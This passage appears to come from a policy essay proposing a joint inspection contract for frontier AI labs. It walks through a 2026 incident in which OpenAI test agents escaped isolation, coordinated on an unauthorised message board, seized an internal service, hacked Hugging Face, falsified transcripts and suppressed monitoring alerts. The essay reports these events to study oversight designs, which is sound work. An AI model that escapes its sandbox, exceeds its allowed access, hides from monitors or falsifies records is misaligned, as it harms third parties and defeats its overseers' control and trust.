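- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and the company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.
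- The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI can't drop these terms by itself the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. This makes them firmer than any safety framework, but the memorandum gives only OpenAI and the attorney general the right to enforce them.

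The memorandum is much weaker as a way to inspect OpenAI. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the ownership and governance changes that need 21 days' notice. California got no right to enter an office, test a model or stop a release. The committee can stop a release but doesn't have to. It is less clear that the committee could stop a training run, because the memorandum specifically lets it halt only releases.

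The committee's members are also in a difficult position because an expensive delay could cost the nonprofit money too. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). At the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and argued that it had never imposed its values on the business.

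There is now some evidence against that view. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed models on other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened, so they may have come before the 2025 terms.

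The group also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consists of part-time board members. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee can't do an inspector's job if it relies on the company to tell it about problems.

OpenAI did meet one deadline. It had a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks early, on 9 September 2026, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. That makes two such directors out of 11.

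After the Hugging Face attack, both states used their general powers. Delaware served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California also served subpoenas, then sued the company and the nonprofit that oversees it, but not for breach of the 2025 terms.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. Whoever is right, regular meetings with senior managers had not given California the records it wanted. A contract that let inspectors read the records directly would have avoided much of this argument.

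The two states got their terms because OpenAI wanted something from them, and most of that leverage disappeared when the restructuring closed. They also had authority over OpenAI only because it was a charity, so they couldn't use the same method on Google or Meta. Attorneys general also face elections, and Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, described an advertising blitz in Delaware's Democratic primary by a group linked to the AI industry. An AI contract should therefore have at least one enforcer who doesn't run for office.

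### What the contract should contain

A joint inspection contract for AI could have eleven main clauses:

1. **Specific duties.** Each developer accepts a common set of duties, such as keeping logs of every hacking test, and adds a schedule for its own systems. The International Accord has a similar structure, with one framework agreement and separate terms for Bangladesh and Pakistan. The contract must also fix which text binds the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the original, since OpenAI promises only that it "may" seek outside input. A developer would need the consent of the chief inspector and the public-interest body to loosen its schedule.

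2. **A mixed board.** Developers choose three members, the public-interest body chooses two and employees choose one. A neutral chair votes when they are tied, because in Bangladesh a chair who stayed neutral left complaints deadlocked. The board appoints the chief inspector and sets the budget but doesn't decide individual cases.

3. **Pooled funding.** Developers pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, a year in advance, so none of them can punish a bad report by withholding a fee. A budget of $100 million would roughly match the nuclear operators' institute in 2010. A developer with $20 billion in revenue that paid half of it would spend 0.25% of its revenue.

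4. **Entry without notice.** Inspectors can visit at any time and have permanent read-only access to logs and monitoring systems. The developer must also preserve the records. In July OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its agents had crashed and accidentally wiped the message board they had been using. Evidence can disappear even when nobody means to hide it.

5. **Staff interviews.** Inspectors choose whom to interview and do it in private. The company can't discipline anyone over such a conversation until an independent reviewer has examined the case. Without this rule, employees who remember the researchers OpenAI dismissed would have good reason to stay quiet.

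6. **Protection of secrets.** Inspectors owe a duty of confidentiality that continues after they leave, and they can't join a rival developer for a year. Board members from other companies never see technical evidence. Without this protection, no developer would sign.

7. **Publication deadlines.** The developer has 14 days to propose redactions, the neutral chair rules on them, and the report appears within six weeks of the inspection. A slow redaction process could otherwise last until the company had replaced the model. The developer also promises not to sue inspectors over honest findings, since the AI Evaluator Forum lists retaliatory lawsuits among the threats to independent evaluators.

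8. **Interim orders.** The chief inspector can stop a specific activity for 72 hours if it poses a serious and immediate danger, and an arbitrator on call can extend the halt to 14 days. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind it until it could show they were safe, according to Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But OpenAI had no duty to obey a letter. The short time limit protects the developer from a mistaken order.

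9. **Repair dates.** Every serious finding has a deadline, and an inspector checks the repair. After the deadline the developer pays a daily charge into the common fund, which grows like the hazard pay that the garment unions sought. At $1 million a day, a repair 30 days late would cost $30 million.

10. **Arbitration.** The contract names the place, the rules and a panel of arbitrators in advance, because it took seven months to complete the tribunal in the Bangladesh cases. The public-interest body can start a claim, and the common fund pays its reasonable costs. The arbitrators publish their rulings, including the company's name, unless this would reveal a security weakness.

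11. **A cost for leaving.** A developer must give a year's notice, and inspectors keep their access during that time. It also loses a deposit. Everyone can see a company leave, so the deposit doesn't have to allow for the chance that nobody notices, as a fine for a hidden breach would. If leaving would gain the developer $100 million, a deposit slightly above that amount is enough.

The clauses on interviews, interim orders and the consequences of leaving would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because they take away powers that developers now have. Other parts are closer to current practice. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, for example, already cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes with evaluators.

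The numbers are starting points. A 72-hour halt, for example, may be too short to examine a complicated training run.

### Competition law

Developers that agree with each other to delay a product risk breaking competition law. Under the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal, whatever the rivals' reasons.

A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

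The contract should therefore keep rivals out of each other's release decisions. Each developer would promise to meet its own safety duties, and an independent inspector would judge the evidence without consulting the other companies. Rivals could then pay for the inspectorate together without agreeing on release dates. A clause requiring all developers to pause whenever one did would be much riskier.

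This design reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it. The developers could ask the Justice Department to review the plan and say whether it intends to sue, but its answer wouldn't stop states or private companies from suing. The Defense Production Act gives firmer protection. It lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the rules get a defence against antitrust claims. But the government supervises the agreement and can refuse to approve it. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for safety inspections.

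### Clearance, privilege and orders to stop training

A private contract can't give anyone access to classified information. In the United States the government grants security clearances, and courts rarely question its decisions. Inspectors could therefore be barred from some of a developer's work for the Pentagon. The inspectorate should employ some people with clearance and require developers to keep classified projects separate from ordinary training. Otherwise a company could hide an embarrassing system from inspectors by connecting it to a classified project.

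Legal privilege keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, but a developer that shows its lawyers' advice to an inspector may lose the privilege and have to show the same document to people who are suing it. The contract can let the developer withhold the advice but not the facts behind it. For example, the developer would still have to show the inspector a log it had sent to a lawyer, because sending the log doesn't make it privileged.

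Developers may still try to keep findings confidential by having lawyers commission every investigation. Capital One tried this with a report on its 2019 data breach, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit. The AI contract should require an ordinary technical report after every serious incident, separate from any legal advice.

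An arbitrator could probably order a developer to stop a training run if the contract clearly gave them that power. Courts can enforce arbitrators' orders to do or stop doing something, as well as awards of money, and they have upheld some bold remedies. In a dispute between the chipmakers AMD and Intel, an arbitrator gave AMD a licence to use Intel's technology in one of AMD's chips, although their contract didn't mention this remedy. California's Supreme Court upheld the award in 1994.

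Time is a bigger difficulty than legal authority. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator has up to 15 days to issue an order after receiving the file, and a training run could do a lot of damage in that time. If the developer then ignored the order, the public-interest body would have to ask a court to enforce it. The chief inspector therefore needs to be able to order the first 72 hours, and a cloud supplier should agree in advance to carry out an arbitrator's order, because an arbitrator can't give orders to a supplier that hasn't signed the contract.

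### Three objections

The first objection is that developers have no reason to sign. The clothing brands signed after more than 1,100 people had died, and frontier AI has had no comparable disaster. The objection is largely right, and appealing to developers' consciences would probably produce something close to the White House Accord.

But developers sometimes need other people's cooperation, as OpenAI did in 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue a public company for hiding serious risks, so it may want independent reports to support what it tells them. California could also agree to settle its lawsuit if OpenAI accepted joint inspection, and a court could enforce the settlement. The settlement would bind only OpenAI at first, but it would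 create an inspectorate that other developers could join.

Developers outside the contract are a second problem. A company that skips the inspections may release models sooner, and some competitors are in countries whose courts would be little help. Ansari also points out that relying on cloud suppliers has limits, because people can run openly published models on their own hardware.

Competition matters less for some duties than for others. A developer can keep logs, isolate dangerous tests and protect staff who speak up whatever its rivals do, because these duties barely reduce its lead. Long pauses would reduce it more, and a contract that ignored competition would lose its members the first time it required one. The contract could require long pauses only when the inspector finds a specific, serious danger, and leave limits on the pace of the whole industry to governments.

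Finally, a contract could delay legislation, because companies could point to their inspectors and argue that a law was unnecessary. This worry is reasonable, because some of the people making safety promises also pay for campaigns against strict rules. Reuters reported that Greg Brockman, who signed the White House Accord for OpenAI, and his wife had donated $25 million to a political group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI said they had donated in a personal capacity.

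A contract doesn't have to weaken the case for a law, though. California's attorney general made his agreement with OpenAI in 2025, and in September 2026 he and other attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Sending the contract's inspection reports to legislators could also help them see which duties were practical and which ones companies broke. The contract should give way to any law with equal or stronger inspection powers, and its signatories should promise not to use it in court to challenge such a law. They could still lobby against one, which no contract is likely to prevent.

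## One incident under the three designs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers have published detailed accounts of the incident, so we can ask how each of the three designs would have handled it.

### From the first warning to the lawsuit

The attack is well established. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and the company's evidence matched OpenAI's when the two compared it on 20 July. What happened inside OpenAI beforehand is much less certain, because nearly all the information comes from OpenAI. The internal dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the technical report published with it.

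| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't | OpenAI only |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop | OpenAI only |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes the evaluations | OpenAI only |
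| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI only |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Public record |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations | OpenAI only |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public, that its models were involved | Both companies |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | OpenAI only |
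| 18 August | OpenAI announces a wider pause in training | OpenAI only |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports | Public record |
| September | California serves a subpoena | Public record |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Public record |

The OpenAI team in late May and the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June both saw that agents were using a message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or realise how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

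OpenAI largely accepts this, although its two accounts differ slightly. In the blog post it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in the technical report it writes "could have". The blog post's timeline also leaves out the alert of 27 June, which was probably OpenAI's clearest chance to stop the evaluation before the attack.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, publicly disclosed it within days and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI admitted its role five days after that disclosure, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, between the disclosure and the admission, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It discovered its role only after the 19 July alert about agents attacking its own systems.

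On the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By 26 August it described the second model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. "Pre-release" may have been loose wording for "unreleased", but whether OpenAI planned to release the model matters in law, because the EU's duties may not cover a model that never goes on the market.

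Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the researchers' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but not why OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue.

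Public officials moved more slowly. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General) and asked it to preserve its records of the attack (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). California's subpoena and lawsuit followed.

California's allegations go well beyond the attack on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI admitted 80 or more losses of control, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them.

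According to the Los Angeles Times, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's account of the warnings gives some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, but no court has ruled on either allegation.

### Under the White House Accord

This section assumes that each design had been fully working since the start of May 2026. Any answer about what would then have happened is a judgement. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were to staff who had many other alerts to deal with.

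OpenAI already had most of the layers in the White House Accord. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed its models and safeguards, and a board committee oversaw its safety work. The Accord would mainly have added the hired auditor.

The internal team could have known about the problem in late May if staff had been required to report every escape from a test. The White House Accord's "as intended" standard would probably have helped, because OpenAI intended to keep these agents off the internet and they got onto it. But it would probably not have revealed the gap in monitoring. OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations, so the monitors could have been working as intended while the agents attacked Hugging Face.

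The auditor would probably have learned of the problem after the attack, unless its contract gave it live access to security alerts. Even with that access, it couldn't have ordered a stop. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation within minutes on 27 June, but its staff decided against it, and an audit later in the year would probably not have changed their minds.

OpenAI is more optimistic about its own controls. It claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack, and catching the same attack again is probably easier than catching a new kind.

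The public would probably have learned no more than it did, because the auditor's findings would have gone to the board. Hugging Face would still have published its disclosure. But if the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have heard nothing.

OpenAI's first repair shows the weakness of letting a company check its own corrections. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents regained internet access early the next day. An internal review that only confirmed the planned fixes were in place would probably have approved the restart. The reviewers would have needed to test the rebuilt system against a capable model, under close supervision, to have a reasonable chance of finding the remaining flaw.

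### With an inspectorate that has powers of entry

No outsider is known to have seen the warnings at OpenAI before July. METR (2026) was already grading incidents by how far agents overstepped their limits, and its examples included breaking out of a test environment, but this was a general warning. A public inspector could have learned about the specific problem by visiting OpenAI or receiving a report from it.

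The value of visits depends on how often they happen. Suppose inspectors came every 90 days, on dates unrelated to events at the company. There were 46 days between 26 May, around the time staff first noticed the problem, and the start of the attack on 11 July:

chance of a visit in time = 46 ÷ 90 ≈ 51%

The chance of a visit falls to about 16% for the 14 days after the alert of 27 June. Visits every 30 days would raise it to about 47% and guarantee at least one visit in the longer period.

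An inspector would also have had to ask for the right records and understand them. If the inspector had an even chance of doing both, quarterly visits would have had only about a one in four chance of uncovering the problem in time. This rough estimate suggests that powers of entry are not enough without frequent visits or live access to records.

A duty to report would probably have worked better. With a 72-hour deadline, the inspectorate would have heard about the 27 June alert by 30 June, 11 days before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after the attack began, and the state's definition of an incident would probably not have covered an escape that had hurt nobody.

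An inspector with the power to issue immediate orders could probably have ordered a stop the same day they understood the danger. An inspectorate that had to ask a court first, as OSHA does, might have needed several days.

The inspectorate could also have helped after 16 July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the inspectorate could have ordered each to check its own agents within a day. OpenAI would then probably have found its connection to the attack by 18 July, two days earlier than it did. It might then have stopped the agents before they took control of more of its own systems on 19 July.

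The public would probably have waited longer for a full account than it did for the reports of 26 August. If the inspectorate, like OSHA, had six months after the attack to issue a citation, its findings might not have appeared until January 2027. But the inspectorate could have asked what employees knew in May and June, a question that the outside researchers' terms excluded. OpenAI would have had to prove that it had corrected the fault, and an inspector could have returned without notice to test the new controls.

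### With a joint inspectorate under contract

Inspectors under the joint contract described earlier would have had permanent access to OpenAI's logs and monitoring systems, so they could have seen the 27 June alert the same day. This access is the design's biggest advantage, and it probably would have given the joint inspectorate the best chance of acting in time.

Jointly appointed inspectors might still have made the same mistake as OpenAI's on-call staff, because a large developer produces far more records than a small team can read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents that made errors the researchers didn't notice for some time. But the inspectors would have had no stake in finishing the evaluation, so they would probably have been more willing to interrupt it.

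Live records can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to California's complaint as described by the Associated Press. A joint inspectorate would therefore need its own copies of the records, stored where the agents could not reach them.

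If the chief inspector had halted the evaluation on 27 June, the first order would have lasted until 30 June. An arbitrator could have extended it to 11 July, the day the attack began. OpenAI might have used that time to correct the fault, but its actual repair in early July didn't hold. If it had restarted the evaluation when the halt expired, agents would probably have escaped again. The inspectors would have had to test the repair before a restart, and the contract's daily charge for late repairs would have given OpenAI a reason to cooperate.

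How long the public waited would have depended on when the inspectors noticed the problem. With a six-week deadline, an inspection that began on 27 June would have produced a public report by 8 August, 18 days before the actual reports, and one that began on 20 July would have done so by 31 August, five days after them. Either way, the inspectors could have included the warnings from May, because OpenAI wouldn't have chosen the dates they examined.

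### The designs side by side

Each entry in the table is a judgement about how the design would have worked in this incident.

| Task | White House Accord | Inspectorate with powers of entry | Joint inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the promise specific | Models must not hack systems, but OpenAI decides what controls and monitoring it needs | Regulator sets minimum rules for isolating and monitoring tests | Contract sets the rules, with a schedule for OpenAI's systems |
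| Observing conduct | OpenAI's staff see the warnings in May and June. The auditor probably sees them after the attack | Inspectors learn by 30 June with a broad 72-hour reporting rule, or by luck from a visit | Inspectors can see the alert on 27 June |
| Judging it | OpenAI's staff, who decided not to stop | Inspectors, subject to appeal | Chief inspector, then an arbitrator |
| Imposing a consequence | OpenAI can stop at once but doesn't have to | A stop within a day if orders take effect immediately, and possible fines | A 72-hour halt, extendable to 14 days, and a daily charge for late repairs |
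| Checking the correction | OpenAI's internal team, then an auditor who reports to the board | OpenAI submits proof, and inspectors return to test it | Inspectors test the repair before the restart |

The joint inspectorate ranks first in this comparison, followed by the public inspectorate and then the White House Accord. Its small lead over the public inspectorate comes mainly from live access to records. A legislature could remove most of that lead by giving public inspectors the same access.

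### Changing one fact at a time

The order changes if the facts are different. These rankings are also judgements, with 1 as the best.

| Facts | White House Accord | Inspectorate with powers of entry | Joint inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident as it happened | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The developer has signed nothing | Doesn't apply | 1 | Doesn't apply |
| The company disputes the finding | 3 | 1, if its orders hold during an appeal | 2 |
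| The hazard would take effect within hours | 1, for the first stop only | 3 | 2 |

**The developer has signed nothing.** The public inspectorate moves from second to first, because its powers don't depend on consent. The other two designs no longer apply, although the company's staff could still choose to stop a test. Even a public inspector can't enter a developer's offices in another country without that country's permission. The United States had no such inspectorate in 2026, so a developer there that had signed nothing would have faced much the same subpoenas and lawsuits as OpenAI did, months after the attack.

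OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility within a day of establishing the connection. Suppose it had instead disputed the finding and insisted that its safeguards were adequate and the evaluations could continue. Under the White House Accord, its board could have agreed with management, and outsiders might never have known that the auditor objected.

Under the joint contract, an arbitrator could have extended the halt while hearing both sides, but if OpenAI had defied the order, only a court could have enforced it. A public inspectorate would probably do better here, provided its order stayed in force during an appeal and carried penalties for disobedience. If an appeal suspended the order, as it can under OSHA's rules, OpenAI might have continued the evaluations for months, and the joint inspectorate would still rank first among the three designs.

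**If the hazard would take effect within hours**, the company ranks first instead of last because only its staff and automatic systems are certain to be there. A joint inspector watching live alerts might also act in time, but a public inspector relying on visits or a 72-hour report almost certainly wouldn't.

OpenAI's record shows that having staff on site isn't always enough to stop an incident in time. On 19 July, its staff began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours after the alert. If the agents had needed only two hours to cause serious harm, they would have done it well before staff acted. The company's new 30-minute limit for checking severe alerts would probably have left enough time to stop them.

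The limit may not always work. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape on 20 September within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. It is unclear whether the alert was severe enough for the limit to apply.

OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove the risk that tired or hopeful staff decide to wait. An outside inspector could test that shutdown before an evaluation began and check the repair before OpenAI restarted the work.
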